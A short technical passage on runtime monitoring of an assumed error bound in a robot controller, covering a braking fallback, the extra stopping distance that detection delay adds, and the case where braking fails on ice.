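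The remaining option is to check the assumed error bound while the system runs. The controller compares each predicted rate with the measured one and switches to a fallback, such as braking, when the difference exceeds ε. This can reveal that the bound is wrong but cannot prove that it always holds, and the controller reacts only after the error has occurred. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop, plus 2 centimetres if detection takes 0.02 seconds. Monitoring therefore requires an additional safety distance. The fallback must also work under the new conditions, and braking may not if the robot has lost its grip on ice.
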